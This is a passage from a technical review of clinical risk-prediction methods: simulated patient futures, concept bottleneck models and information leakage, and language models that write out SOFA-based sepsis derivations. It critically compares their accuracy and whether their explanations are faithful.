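*Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation* (Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in ETHOS, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, and ARES, a risk system built on ETHOS. ARES simulates at least 100 futures for each patient. If 12 of 100 futures include a death in hospital, the estimated risk is 12%.

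A hundred futures are too few to estimate the risk of rare outcomes well. If a patient's true risk is 2%, the chance that none of the 100 futures contains the outcome is 0.98^100, or about 13%, and the screen would then show a risk of zero. Simulating more futures helps but takes more computing. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) offers a partial solution. At each step, its method uses the probability the model gave to the outcome as well as the event the program drew. A future can then contribute to the risk estimate even if the outcome never occurs in it.

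The largest test of this approach comes from Epic, a company that makes medical record software. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained their Comet models on 115 billion events from 118 million patients. They had to adjust the formula because some simulations reached their maximum length before covering the whole period:

```
risk = futures with the outcome in time /
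       (futures with the outcome in time + futures that covered the whole period without it)
```

Suppose 6 of 60 futures contain a stroke within two years, 44 cover the full two years without a stroke, and 10 stop early without a stroke. The formula leaves out the last 10 and gives 6/50, or 12%. If all 60 had run to the end, the share with a stroke could have been anywhere from 10% to 27%.

Both groups compared their simulations with models trained directly on each outcome. The table gives AUROC values.

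| Model | Outcome | Simulated futures | Best direct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHOS | Death in hospital | 0.936 | 0.887 |
| ETHOS | Intensive care admission | 0.927 | 0.918 |
| ETHOS | Unusually long stay | 0.849 | 0.815 |
| Comet | Readmission within 30 days | 0.770 | 0.717 |

Simulation did not always predict better. For patients starting a new drug for high cholesterol, the direct models predicted every diagnosis better than Comet did, and Waxler and colleagues don't know why. For six diseases new to the patient, Comet had the higher AUROC for only one, though it did better on all six by a measure suited to rare outcomes. The direct models were mostly decision trees that used counts of past events and ignored their order. Comet's advantage may therefore come partly from processing the record as a sequence, which a direct model could also do.

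*Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026), a more recent simulator that also covers children, generally performs as well as its predecessor or better. Its developers tested it only on past records, and they caution that predicting what follows a treatment change does not estimate the effect of that change.

### What one future or an average hides

Simulation gives a probability only if researchers simulate the same patient many times and count the results. Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2025), in *EHR2Path*, simulated hospital stays hour by hour from MIMIC-IV records, including physicians' notes. They ran 500 simulations for each task, apparently one per patient, and checked whether the patient died within 24 hours in each. They also trained two specialized versions, one that still simulated the hours in between and one that predicted only the outcome.

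| Version | Deaths caught | Survivors correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| General simulation | 16% | 98% |
| Simulation specialized for the task | 64% | 90% |
| Direct prediction of the outcome | 72% | 94% |

The general simulation missed most deaths. A single simulated day usually follows a common course, and even high-risk patients survive most days. The specialized simulation performed much closer to direct prediction but still did worse on both measures. At least with these models, a hospital that wanted to see the intermediate events would have to accept somewhat less accurate predictions.

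Makarov and colleagues simulated 30 futures with DT-GPT but averaged them before assigning a label. Suppose hemoglobin falls to 7.0 in nine of the futures and stays at 9.0 in the other 21. The average is 8.4, which is above their limit of 7.5 for severe anemia, but counting the futures below that limit would give a 30% risk of severe anemia.

Averaging may partly explain DT-GPT's uneven results. Its AUROC was 0.793 for mild anemia but 0.506 for severe anemia, no better than guessing. For a high white cell count it was 0.578, below the 0.616 from repeating the last value. The researchers attribute the severe anemia result to its rarity, since it occurred in 1.2% of cases. But they found that averaging sometimes hid changes that individual futures had captured. If they could have known which of the 30 futures was closest to the truth and used only that one, the error would have fallen by 26%.

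A model can also give a probability without any simulation. In *Differentiable latent structure discovery for interpretable forecasting in clinical time series*, Lerner, Feydy and colleagues (2026) forecast creatinine, mean blood pressure and norepinephrine, which all count toward the SOFA score, for 1,008 patients with septic shock. Their model gives a range for each forecast and describes how the measurements vary together. With 15 additional inputs, the ranges contained the real value 96% of the time, compared with 84% for a similar model without the learned structure. The short-term forecasts cover only six hours, but the ranges and the description of how measurements vary together are close to what a label rule would need to produce a reliable probability of sepsis.

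### Where the label comes from in a simulation

In ETHOS and Comet, the outcome is usually an event that the model generates, such as an admission, a death or a diagnosis code. For example, a simulated future would count as sepsis if it included a sepsis code. No published rule connects that code to the simulated measurements, so a future could include the code when all six organs are healthy, or lack it when all six are failing. A physician therefore can't check by hand how the label follows from the measurements, as they could in a forecast-then-label model.

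Researchers could instead apply the Sepsis-3 rule to every simulated future, but the current simulators are not well suited to this. The circulation score requires vital signs and the doses patients actually receive, and Comet leaves out both. ETHOS and Comet store each laboratory result only as one of ten ranges, each holding a tenth of all results. If one range for creatinine ran from 1.1 to 1.4, it would contain the SOFA threshold of 1.2, so a result in that range could mean a kidney score of either 0 or 1. When Comet's developers needed an exact value, they drew one at random from the range. Renc and colleagues list sepsis among the risks that ARES could add, but they did not test it.

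ICare-DT is also less like forecast-then-label than the name "digital twin" suggests. Li and colleagues forecast events directly from the model's internal summary of the patient, without simulating future measurements. They found that decision trees given the same hours of data predicted the crossings slightly better.

### Simulated events as explanations

Waxler and colleagues describe simulated futures as "a unique form of interpretability", because clinicians can study the events that lead to an outcome. They checked whether diagnoses, drugs and tests appeared about as often in the simulations as in real records, and whether the same pairs occurred together. Comet did well on both, so its futures are realistic on average. These checks don't address the claim about interpretability. A realistic future can still be wrong for the patient in question, and the researchers leave for later work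 the study of how clinicians use the futures.

Renc and colleagues acknowledge that ARES reduces its simulations to a single number and makes no use of the events in them. Its explanation is a curve of the estimated risk after each event so far. In one patient, an order for a lactate test raised the estimated combined risk of death, intensive care or a long stay from 0.41 to 0.56. The result then lowered the estimate, which a physician might well find strange, because the result was in the second-highest tenth of all results. The curve faithfully shows how the estimate changed, and it reveals that the decision to order a test affected the estimate.

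When Makarov and colleagues asked DT-GPT which variables had influenced its forecasts, its most common answers were the type of treatment, the patient's general fitness and the white cell count. The researchers then showed that its hemoglobin forecasts differed between treatments and fitness levels, as hemoglobin levels do in real patients. This makes the answers plausible, but they concede that the answers may not be true. To test them, someone would have to change the treatment in the record and see whether the forecast changed.

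Pellegrini and colleagues ran automatic checks on their simulated measurements for impossible values, sudden jumps and inconsistent blood pressures. These were rare, and about as common as in real records. *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) retrained ETHOS with rewards for predicting the right outcome. The simulated events became more like the real ones, even though the rewards could have taught the model to skip the events before the outcome. The paper also tested how well a simple decision tree could predict readmission from the simulated events.

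That comes closest to testing the events themselves, but it still doesn't show whether the model's prediction depended on them. An intervention test could show this. Researchers would take a simulated future in which the kidneys fail and the patient then dies, replace the kidney failure with normal results, and rerun the simulation from that point many times. If the patient died just as often, the kidney failure would appear in the simulated future but not be a reason for the prediction. None of these groups reports such a test.

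## Learned intermediate variables and hidden information

A fixed label rule can use only the numbers it receives, and a display can show a physician all of them. Many developers train the second step too, often together with the first. The screen still shows named quantities followed by a prediction, but training can encode information in those quantities that is unrelated to their names, and the second step can learn to use it.

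### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its label from those predictions. For a photograph of a skin lesion, the concepts might be 18 visual features that dermatologists look for, and the label might be "benign" or "malignant". Each training case includes the input x, the true concepts c and the true label y. Researchers train one function, g, to predict the concepts from the input, and another, f, to predict the label from the concepts.

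Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two functions, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Here L_c is the error in the concepts and L_y is the error in the label:

```
Independent   choose g to minimize  L_c(g(x), c)
              choose f to minimize  L_y(f(c), y)

Sequential    choose g to minimize  L_c(g(x), c)
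              then choose f to minimize  L_y(f(g(x)), y)

Joint         choose g and f together to minimize
              λ × L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y)
```

With independent training, f learns from the true concepts and receives g's predictions only when the model is in use. With sequential training, f learns from g's predictions, including their systematic errors. With joint training, errors in the predicted label also change g, and λ sets how much concept accuracy counts. If λ is 0, the concepts aren't trained to match their names, and the result is a direct label model.

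The models also differ in what g passes to f. A hard concept is either 0 or 1. A soft concept is a probability such as 0.63, and some models pass a number with no upper or lower limit. A hard concept can encode only a yes-or-no answer, but the decimals of a soft concept can encode additional information.

The 2024 Heidelberg forecaster corresponds to an independently trained g, and the SOFA table replaces f. The forecaster outputs continuous numbers, which can carry as much extra information as soft concepts can, but the SOFA table can't be trained to extract it.

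### How a concept comes to encode the label

Parisini and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small artificial dataset. Each case has two yes-or-no concepts, c1 and c2, and the label is c1 OR c2, so it is 1 unless both concepts are 0. They trained a hard model and two soft ones, with λ = 1 and λ = 0.01, and plotted the activations for c1, which are the numbers g outputs for that concept.

In the hard model, the activations for c1 clustered near 0 and 1, like the true concept's values, apart from some uncertain cases near 0.5. In the soft model with λ at 1, they also varied with c2 and with the label. With λ at 0.01, they resembled the label more than c1.

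Some made-up numbers show how one activation can do both jobs:

| True c1 | True c2 | Label | Activation for c1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, these activations identify c1 correctly in every row, so a test of concept accuracy would not reveal a problem. But they also identify the label correctly in every row if the cutoff is 0.25, so f can predict the label without c2.

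Now suppose that f uses the cutoff of 0.25 and that an expert looks at the second case. The expert knows that c1 is absent and corrects the 0.4 to 0. Although this correction is accurate, it changes the model's answer from 1 to 0, which is wrong because c2 is present.

The trained models behaved similarly. When Parisini and colleagues replaced the activations with the true concepts one at a time, the hard model became steadily more accurate, while the models with more leakage did worse. Yet the hard model and the soft model with λ = 1 had almost the same concept accuracy before any concepts were replaced.

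### Measuring leakage

Leakage has a precise definition in terms of mutual information, I(a; b), which is how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. A concept leaks information about the label if the predicted concept, ĉ, reveals more about the label than the true concept does:

```
I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

leakage score = [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y),  or 0 if this is negative
```

H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. If the four cases in the table are equally common, H(y) is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true c1 removes 0.31 bits of this uncertainty, and knowing the activation removes all 0.81. The leakage score is therefore (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81, or about 0.62.

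The second kind of leakage occurs between concepts, when two predicted concepts contain more information about each other than the true concepts do. In an intensive care model, for example, the predicted kidney score might be a far more reliable guide to the predicted liver score than real kidney function is to real liver function.

To check whether the scores matter in practice, Parisini and colleagues compared them with a measure of lost accuracy. They gave the true concepts to the model's own f and to a separate f trained on them, and measured how much less accurate the model's own f was. In one pair of models trained on images of simple shapes, both predicted every concept and label correctly. When given the true concepts, one model's f was as accurate as the separate f, and the other's was 67 percentage points less accurate.

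Across eight datasets, the correlation between this loss and the score for leakage from the label ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always statistically significant. For leakage between concepts, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant on five datasets. The label-leakage score outperformed an older measure on every dataset, but the older measure correlated slightly better than the concept-leakage score on three, although the paper says that both scores outperform it on all eight.

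The first score had its weakest correlation, 0.49, on the skin lesions, the only medical dataset. At that level, the score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the loss. Developers could use it to choose between versions of a model, but it can't replace an intervention test. According to Parisini and colleagues, a model can pass an intervention test and still have leakage, although failing one proves leakage.

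They also found that leakage increased when λ was low and when the activations had more capacity than the concepts needed. Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using an f that was too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine. Their medical example of missing concepts is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts describes, so the model may learn to encode that information in a concept such as tumor grade.

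An overly simple f would be a risk with SOFA. If developers jointly trained a forecaster with an f that only adds up weighted measurements, f couldn't reproduce SOFA's thresholds or its rule that the kidney score is the worse of the creatinine and urine scores. Training would then push the forecaster to distort its creatinine and urine forecasts to compensate.

### Leakage without the label

Parisini and colleagues note that sequentially trained models can leak about as much as jointly trained ones, even though the label plays no part in training g. This happens because g computes each concept from the whole input. A forecaster might predict a slightly higher bilirubin for any patient who looks ill, because that reduces its average error. The forecast could then predict sepsis better than the true bilirubin does. A trained second step would learn to use this extra information, whereas the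 SOFA table uses only the range the forecast falls in.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the loss functions. The concept error forces an activation to contain the concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. In the worst case, an activation could encode the entire input and still have no concept error. They propose adding a loss term that penalizes any part of an activation that the true concept can't predict.

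*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the leakage score into the loss. The paper treats leakage as a failure of faithfulness because the model uses something other than the concept named in the explanation. A first version without the penalty sorted news articles into categories, and the concepts it predicted worst also leaked the most. It was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 98.5% for a model without concepts, so its accuracy did not reveal the leakage.

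Another approach goes further and uses no concept labels. Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, train a forecaster to predict the next value of a signal, such as a brain recording, and then freeze it. Their program cuts the signal where it departed most from the forecast and sorts the segments into 8, 16 or 32 groups according to how they differed from the forecast. These groups serve as the concepts, and only a small final classifier learns from the class labels.

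The researchers describe the concepts as immune to the leakage that occurs when a trained concept extractor encodes label information in its concepts. That follows from the design, because neither the forecaster nor the grouping receives labels. But the groups have no names until somebody inspects them, so there is no true concept to compare a prediction with, and a physician can't correct "group 7" as they could correct a creatinine forecast.

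### Concept models built from intensive care records

The closest learned relative of forecast-then-label predicts death instead of sepsis. Kumar, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Self-explaining Neural Network with Concept-based Explanations for ICU Mortality Prediction*, used 22,944 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-IV, 8.9% of which ended in death in hospital. At each point in a stay, the model forecasts the highest score that each of the six SOFA organs will reach in the next 24 hours, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It then computes the risk of death over the same period:

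```
risk = S(w1 × lungs + w2 × kidneys + ... + w6 × brain)

S(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

The researchers trained the whole model jointly, giving the error in the organ scores ten times the weight of the error in the mortality prediction. Its AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.909 for the same network without the organ scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Predicting the organ scores did not measurably reduce accuracy.

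Joint training makes leakage possible, but the weights are a more obvious problem. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, f is the same for every patient. Here, a separate part of the network uses the whole record to compute the six weights for each patient and hour, so information can affect the risk through the weights as well as through the organ scores. Suppose two patients have a forecast kidney score of 0.75 and zeros for every other organ. If the kidney weight is 0.2 for one and 0.9 for the other, their risks are 54% and 66%, a difference the organ scores do not explain. In principle, the six scores could be identical for every patient, and all the differences in risk could come from the weights.

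The published formula also cannot give any patient a risk of death below 50%, because the scores and weights are never negative and so S never returns less than 0.5. Either the outputs aren't meant as probabilities or the program contains a term that the formula omits. In both cases, a physician could not reproduce the risk from the published description, whereas they could reproduce a SOFA score from its own.

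Kumar and colleagues present the weights as an explanation of why a patient died. In their example, a patient died 80 hours after admission. The model gave the most weight to the liver for the first 20 hours, then to the kidneys, and later, as the risk rose, to several organs at once. This account is plausible, which is part of how the researchers define interpretability. They compared the forecast organ scores with the real ones, but they don't report testing for leakage or changing an organ score to check the result.

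*Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data* (Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2021) uses intermediate variables that summarize the past and are fully defined by formulas, such as the slope of a patient's blood pressure or the share of hours it spent below a threshold. Training sets the thresholds and the number of hours to look back. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, then predicts death. A physician could compare a learned blood pressure threshold with the 70 mmHg in the SOFA table. The difficulty is that there are 364 summaries, 13 for each of 28 variables.

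In *Learning Optimal Summaries of Clinical Time-series with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022) grouped such summaries into concepts to shorten the list. Their model uses six hours of data to predict whether a patient will need drugs to raise blood pressure. Of the 15,552 patients in their MIMIC-III sample, 1,528 did. Nobody labeled any concepts, so the loss function has no term for concept error. It rewards accurate predictions and penalizes concepts that use many features or resemble one another. A selection step then keeps an average of at most ten features per concept.

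An intensive care specialist who reviewed the groups recognized clinical ideas in some, while others had no obvious medical meaning. The leakage score can't be computed for such a model because it requires a true value for each concept. Leakage in the ordinary sense would arise only once someone named a group. If a physician calls a group "kidney function" and it also contains a blood pressure slope, the name is misleading, but readers can see the mistake in the list of features. This is an advantage over a neural network that outputs a single number called "kidneys".

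### Forecasts shown beside a risk score

Some models forecast measurements but don't use those forecasts to reach their prediction. *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury* (Tomašev et al., 2019) describes the best-known example, a model trained on the records of about 700,000 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It predicts the risk of acute kidney injury within 48 hours and also forecasts the results of related blood tests, such as creatinine.

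The network condenses the record into an internal summary, and separate output layers compute the risk score and the blood test forecasts from it, so the risk score is not calculated from the forecasts. Forecasting was an additional training task, which can help a network form a better summary. The two outputs will often agree because they share the summary, but the design does not guarantee it. The screen could show a high risk beside a flat creatinine forecast, and the forecast would not explain the risk.

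This was a choice. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury largely by a rise in creatinine, so a program could apply the diagnostic thresholds to the creatinine forecasts to get a label. It could also display that label next to the risk score and warn the physician when the two differ.

*Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) describes a similar pair of predictions for patients at two Korean hospitals. One model predicts kidney injury within seven days, and another predicts creatinine for up to 72 hours. Because the periods differ, a high risk score and a steady creatinine forecast can both be right if the injury begins on the fifth day. A physician who took the forecast as the reason for the risk score would find this confusing.

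### What a physician can learn by editing a value

Suppose the physician in the earlier blocked-catheter case changes the forecast urine output from 150 to 600 mL. What this shows depends on how the developers built the model.

| Design | Effect of the edit | What the physician can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, with a forecaster trained without the label | The label changes as the SOFA table requires | Which label the definition gives for these values |
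| Second step trained on true measurements | The prediction follows a pattern learned from past patients | How the model treats patients with these values |
| Both steps trained together | The prediction changes, but the edit may also erase hidden information | Only what this program outputs after the edit |
| Forecast shown beside a risk score | The score stays the same | That the score does not depend on the displayed forecast |

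The first two designs give the edit a clear meaning, but only the first lets the physician check the result against a published definition. In the second, if age is an input to f, f might have learned that low urine output matters less in older patients. That could be medically sound or an accident of the training data.

With joint training, a correction can do harm, as in the example with c1 and c2. If the model had stored signs of heart failure in the urine forecast, typing in 600 would delete them. The risk might then fall much further than the urine output justifies, and the physician would see only a reassuring number. The model by Kumar and colleagues has a further problem, because editing its kidney score does not change the six weights, which the network computed from a record that includes the faulty urine readings.

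Correcting a yes-or-no concept also requires choosing a number to enter, and unbounded activations have no natural value for "present". Almudévar and colleagues explain that developers usually substitute the 5th percentile of the activations for "absent" and the 95th for "present". An edit therefore replaces the original activation with a typical high or low value, whatever else that activation contained. A forecast in milliliters avoids this problem because the physician can type in the corrected amount.

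### The case for allowing leakage

Not everyone thinks developers should eliminate leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that a ban makes models impractical whenever the concepts are incomplete. Concepts are complete if the input contains nothing more about the label once the true concepts are known:

```
I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0
```

Real datasets seldom meet this condition, because labeling concepts is expensive and nobody can list in advance everything that will matter. If the concepts don't include scales, for example, a model will recognize reptiles poorly unless it gets the information some other way.

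Espinosa Zarlenga measured the accuracy lost by limiting hidden information, using photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 of the 112 available concepts. An independently trained model with little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model, whose second step also received 500 unnamed values computed from the photograph, identified 73.3%. Both models predicted the named concepts about equally well.

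The paper calls leakage benign if the model retains the information about the label that the named concepts lack, and stores the information about each named concept in the part that an edit replaces. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that measures the error in the predicted label when every named concept has its true value. Correcting the hybrid model's concepts improved its predictions only when the loss included this term, and the model then remained more accurate than the independent one.

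This is good evidence against the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. The paper's evidence that the hybrid model is equally interpretable is weaker. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, almost as many as between two training runs of the independent model (4.45). But the two models' accuracies differ by almost 26 percentage points, so they must give different answers for at least a quarter of the photographs. Since they predict the named concepts about equally well, most of that difference probably comes from the 500 unnamed values, which a list of the top five would rarely include.

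It also matters where the extra information sits. In a test with animal photographs and only 9 of 85 concepts, some jointly trained models without a separate channel beat the independent model at first, but became less accurate as the researchers supplied the true concepts, because each correction overwrote leaked information. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage can seriously interfere with corrections when new data differ from the training data, as they would for a model trained at one hospital and used at another.

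For Sepsis-3, the true measurements and the suspicion of infection together determine the label completely. I(Y; X | C) is therefore 0, and the argument from incompleteness does not apply to the true measurements.

A version of the argument does apply to the forecasts, because they are only estimates of the true measurements. As in the earlier illustration with six organs, applying the fixed rule to the best single forecasts can give "no sepsis" when sepsis is more likely than not. A second step trained on forecasts and real outcomes could learn that sepsis often follows forecasts like these. It would predict better than the fixed rule, but physicians could no longer check its answer against the definition. Applying the fixed rule to many simulated days would avoid this trade-off.

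The defense is much stronger for labels that no formula defines. Death depends on age, cancer and many other things that the six organ scores don't measure. The same is true of sepsis if the label is a physician's diagnosis, since organ scores barely separated the septic patients from the others in the Mannheim unit. For such labels, a model limited to SOFA measurements would have to be less accurate, so a separate channel for everything else would be a reasonable choice. If the second step adds up its inputs, the screen could show that channel's total contribution beside those of the organs. A physician could then see how much of the risk the named measurements leave unexplained.

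## Language models that write out the steps

In 2025, members of the Heidelberg group replaced the list of forecasts with prose by training a language model to write out, in order, a patient's current measurements, the forecasts, the organ scores and the sepsis label. A physician can read the result like a colleague's note, and the model can learn exceptions to the rule from corrected examples. However, the language model now produces the label instead of a program, so the design doesn't guarantee that the label follows from the steps above it.

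### Fifteen thousand worked examples

*Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler, 2025) is a revised and retitled version of the paper with the 75-year-old man. The researchers took their data from MIMIC-III and turned each patient's first day into text, listing every reading with its time. The text ends with a statement of whether doctors suspect an infection and the question of whether the patient will count as septic the next day. The researchers also wrote a template for the example answers, which a program fills in from the real records of both days. One sentence, for example, gives the total urine output, the highest creatinine and the resulting kidney score.

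They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 15,000 of these examples. The training text does not include the SOFA table, so the model had to learn the thresholds from the examples.

The researchers compared three trained systems with five models that received only a prompt with the full rules and one worked example. The prompted models were the same Llama model without the training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a model trained on medical texts (Me-LLaMA), and two models built for step-by-step reasoning (a small DeepSeek model and Qwen3.6-27B).

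The first trained system works from the text alone, and the other two also use the 2024 forecaster. In the "pipeline" system, the forecaster's weights stay fixed and its predictions appear in the prompt. In the "multimodal" system, a small connecting network converts the forecaster's output into the language model's internal format, and the researchers train all the parts together.

That joint training removes one safeguard of the 2024 design, which kept the label out of the forecaster's training. The multimodal system learns to write text that ends with the sepsis label, so errors in the label can now change the forecaster. The physician also never sees the forecaster's output, only the forecasts the language model writes after receiving it.

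### How the researchers marked the text

The researchers scored the text on derivation correctness (whether each step follows from the one before) and value correctness (whether the numbers match the later record).

For a third measure, forced derivation correctness, the researchers replace the model's text with the correct text up to the last measurement for an organ. The model continues from there, and a program checks whether its next steps follow.

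The program extracts the numbers from the text and accepts errors of up to 5%. For nearly all SOFA totals, the forecast must therefore match exactly. If the real urine output is 1,000 mL, any forecast from 950 to 1,050 mL counts as correct, while 1,060 mL and 100 mL count as equally wrong. Value correctness thus measures how often forecasts fall within 5% of the real value, but not how far off the others are.

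### Good arithmetic, poor forecasts

The multimodal system had the highest F1 score for sepsis of the eight systems. The table shows the scores for its text about the second day on both measures.

| Step | Follows from the step before | Matches the later record |
|---|---|---|
| Brain score | 100% | 76.0% |
| Circulation score | 96.5% | 74.5% |
| Lung score | 99.5% | 78.0% |
| Clotting score | 96.6% | 83.4% |
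| Liver score | 99.2% | 94.5% |
| Kidney score | 100% | 47.3% |
| Total SOFA score | 100% | 24.3% |
| Sepsis label | 100% | 88.2% |

The figures in the left column are close to perfect. About 8% of the texts would contain an organ score that doesn't follow from the values beside it if no two errors fell on the same patient, and 3.5% would if the errors overlapped as much as possible. With a programmed label rule, none would.

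The right column falls because the forecasts are poor. The system's forecasts were within 5% of the actual value in 46% of cases for creatinine, 29% for mean arterial pressure and 18% for urine output. The version trained on text alone correctly copied or calculated the same three values for the first day at least 96% of the time, so it could reliably find numbers in a record.

An organ score can be right even when the forecast measurement is off, because the score depends only on which side of the thresholds the measurement falls. The circulation score was right for three patients in four, even though most of the pressure forecasts missed by more than 5%. But the total score is right only if all six organ scores are right or their errors cancel out, which happened for about one patient in four.

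The system's kidney scores were worse than those of two prompted models, Qwen (65.8%) and the larger Llama (62.0%). Staniek and colleagues suggest that urine output is harder to forecast because it is a daily sum and staff record it irregularly.

The figures for the version trained on text alone are inconsistent. That version got the first-day total right for 97.9% of patients and the second-day total right for 20.3%, so both must have been right for at least 18.2%. The change between the totals would also be right for those patients, but the paper reports only 15.1%. The cause may be the 5% test, which can't score a patient whose real change was zero because it divides the predicted value by the real one.

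### The sepsis labels

All eight systems were less accurate than a program that always answered "no sepsis." Such a program would be right 92.7% of the time, because only 7.3% of the test patients met the sepsis criteria on the second day.

| System | Accuracy | Sepsis cases caught | F1 score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompted | 83.4% | 33.2% | 0.231 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 85.7% | 11.8% | 0.108 |
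| Me-LLaMA, prompted | 76.3% | 45.5% | 0.220 |
| DeepSeek, prompted | 69.2% | 9.1% | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, prompted | 89.1% | 8.1% | 0.101 |
| Llama 8B, trained on text | 88.6% | 26.3% | 0.254 |
| Pipeline | 87.7% | 33.6% | 0.272 |
| Multimodal | 88.2% | 38.6% | 0.309 |
| Always "no sepsis" | 92.7% | 0% | 0 |

In 1,000 such patients, the multimodal system would catch about 28 of the 73 with sepsis and raise about 72 false alarms, each with a clear, correctly calculated explanation for the physician.

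The revised paper also adds a comparison missing from the 2024 experiments, a model trained to predict sepsis directly. The multimodal system with a direct output in place of the written steps had an F1 score of 0.277. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scored between 0.300 and 0.332 on the same 24 hours of data. Writing out the steps therefore lowered accuracy little, if at all, but the system that did so didn't outperform XGBoost, a much simpler program. The researchers conclude that the long forecasting period limits all of these methods.

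### Learning exceptions

A few lines of code can apply the table with far less computation than a language model, and Staniek and colleagues say they don't aim to replace a calculator. They want a physician to correct the model's text when a patient is a special case, for example because a chronic illness explains an abnormal value. Nobody has a complete list of such cases, so the model would have to learn them from the corrections. No real corrections exist yet, so the researchers simulated them.

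One experiment used exceptions from the medical literature for the brain, clotting, liver and kidney scores. The trained model's first-day total, with the exceptions applied, was right for 97.9% of patients. The best prompted model's total was right for 40.7%, but that model was given the exceptions only in a single example, without a statement of the rule.

The other experiment used artificial exceptions. The researchers assigned diagnosis codes to patients at random and changed the score of the matching organ. They kept some codes out of the training data to see whether the model would treat them like related codes. The exceptions altered more than 40% of the SOFA totals, and the model's totals followed the altered rules every time, whether or not the codes had been in the training data.

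The unfamiliar codes look much like the familiar ones, which makes this result less impressive. For heart failure, the model was trained on I50.0 and I50.9 and tested on I50.1. For the kidneys, it was trained on N18.9 and N28 and tested on N19. A model could pass by learning that codes beginning with N concern the kidneys. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment covers only new codes within a scheme they constructed, not exceptions that are medically new.

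Learned exceptions also make it harder for physicians to check the label. Unlike a programmed exception, which anyone can read in the code, a learned one exists only in the model's weights, so physicians would find out how far it extends by watching which patients it affects.

### Does the label depend on the written steps?

The first version of the paper presented derivation correctness as a measure of faithfulness. The revised version withdraws that claim, stating that the measure "does not prove that the chain reflects the computation behind the model's prediction". The revision is right, because derivation correctness shows only that the sentences agree with each other. A model could predict "sepsis" directly from the record and write forecasts that lead to the same answer, and every step would still follow from the one before.

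Such a direct route is plausible here. The direct-output version predicted sepsis almost as well without writing any steps, so the record contains enough information to make the prediction directly.

The forced test gives better evidence, although the researchers introduced it to exclude derivations that are correct for trivial reasons. A model that writes the same SOFA total for both days can correctly report a change of 0, even if both totals are wrong. The forced test puts the real values in the text, so the model has to subtract two numbers that may differ. In this test, the share of correct SOFA changes fell from 89.1% to 47.7% for the prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model and stayed at 100% for the three trained systems.

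The forced result also bears on faithfulness, as the kidney score shows. When the multimodal system wrote its own forecasts, its second-day kidney score matched the real one for 47% of patients. When the researchers inserted the real second-day measurements, the kidney score followed from them in every case. The patient record it receives ends with the first day, so the system must have used the inserted text to produce those scores.

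The evidence is weaker for the liver. The system already gets the liver score right for 94.5% of patients, so it could do well in the forced test even if the inserted bilirubin had little effect on its answers.

The forced test also doesn't recreate a physician editing the text. The inserted values are always true and consistent with each other. Because the organ scores, the total and the change all lead to the same answer, the test can't show which sentence the label depends on.

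### The missing test

A stricter check would be to write a wrong value into the text and see whether the model's output changes. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers tested Claude models this way in 2023 by inserting mistakes into intermediate steps of their written reasoning. They also cut the reasoning short or paraphrased it. Staniek and colleagues say they have not tested the effect of altering the text.

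The 75-year-old man from the earlier example would be a good test case. His total rises from 5 to 9 because his forecast urine output is 150 mL.

| Edit to the text | What should follow | Sign that the model bypassed the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Urine output 150 → 600 mL | Kidney score 0, total 5, no sepsis | The kidney score stays at 4 |
| Kidney score 4 → 0, urine left at 150 mL | Total 5, no sepsis | The total is still 9 |
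| Second-day total 9 → 5, organ scores left alone | No change, no sepsis | The label is still sepsis |
| First-day total 5 → 8 | A rise of 1, no sepsis | The model reports a rise of 4 |

The last edit would be the most demanding test, because the record contains the measurements behind the true first-day total. The model could recalculate the 5 from them instead of using the inserted 8. The researchers already have software that inserts text and lets the model continue, so they would only have to change the inserted values.

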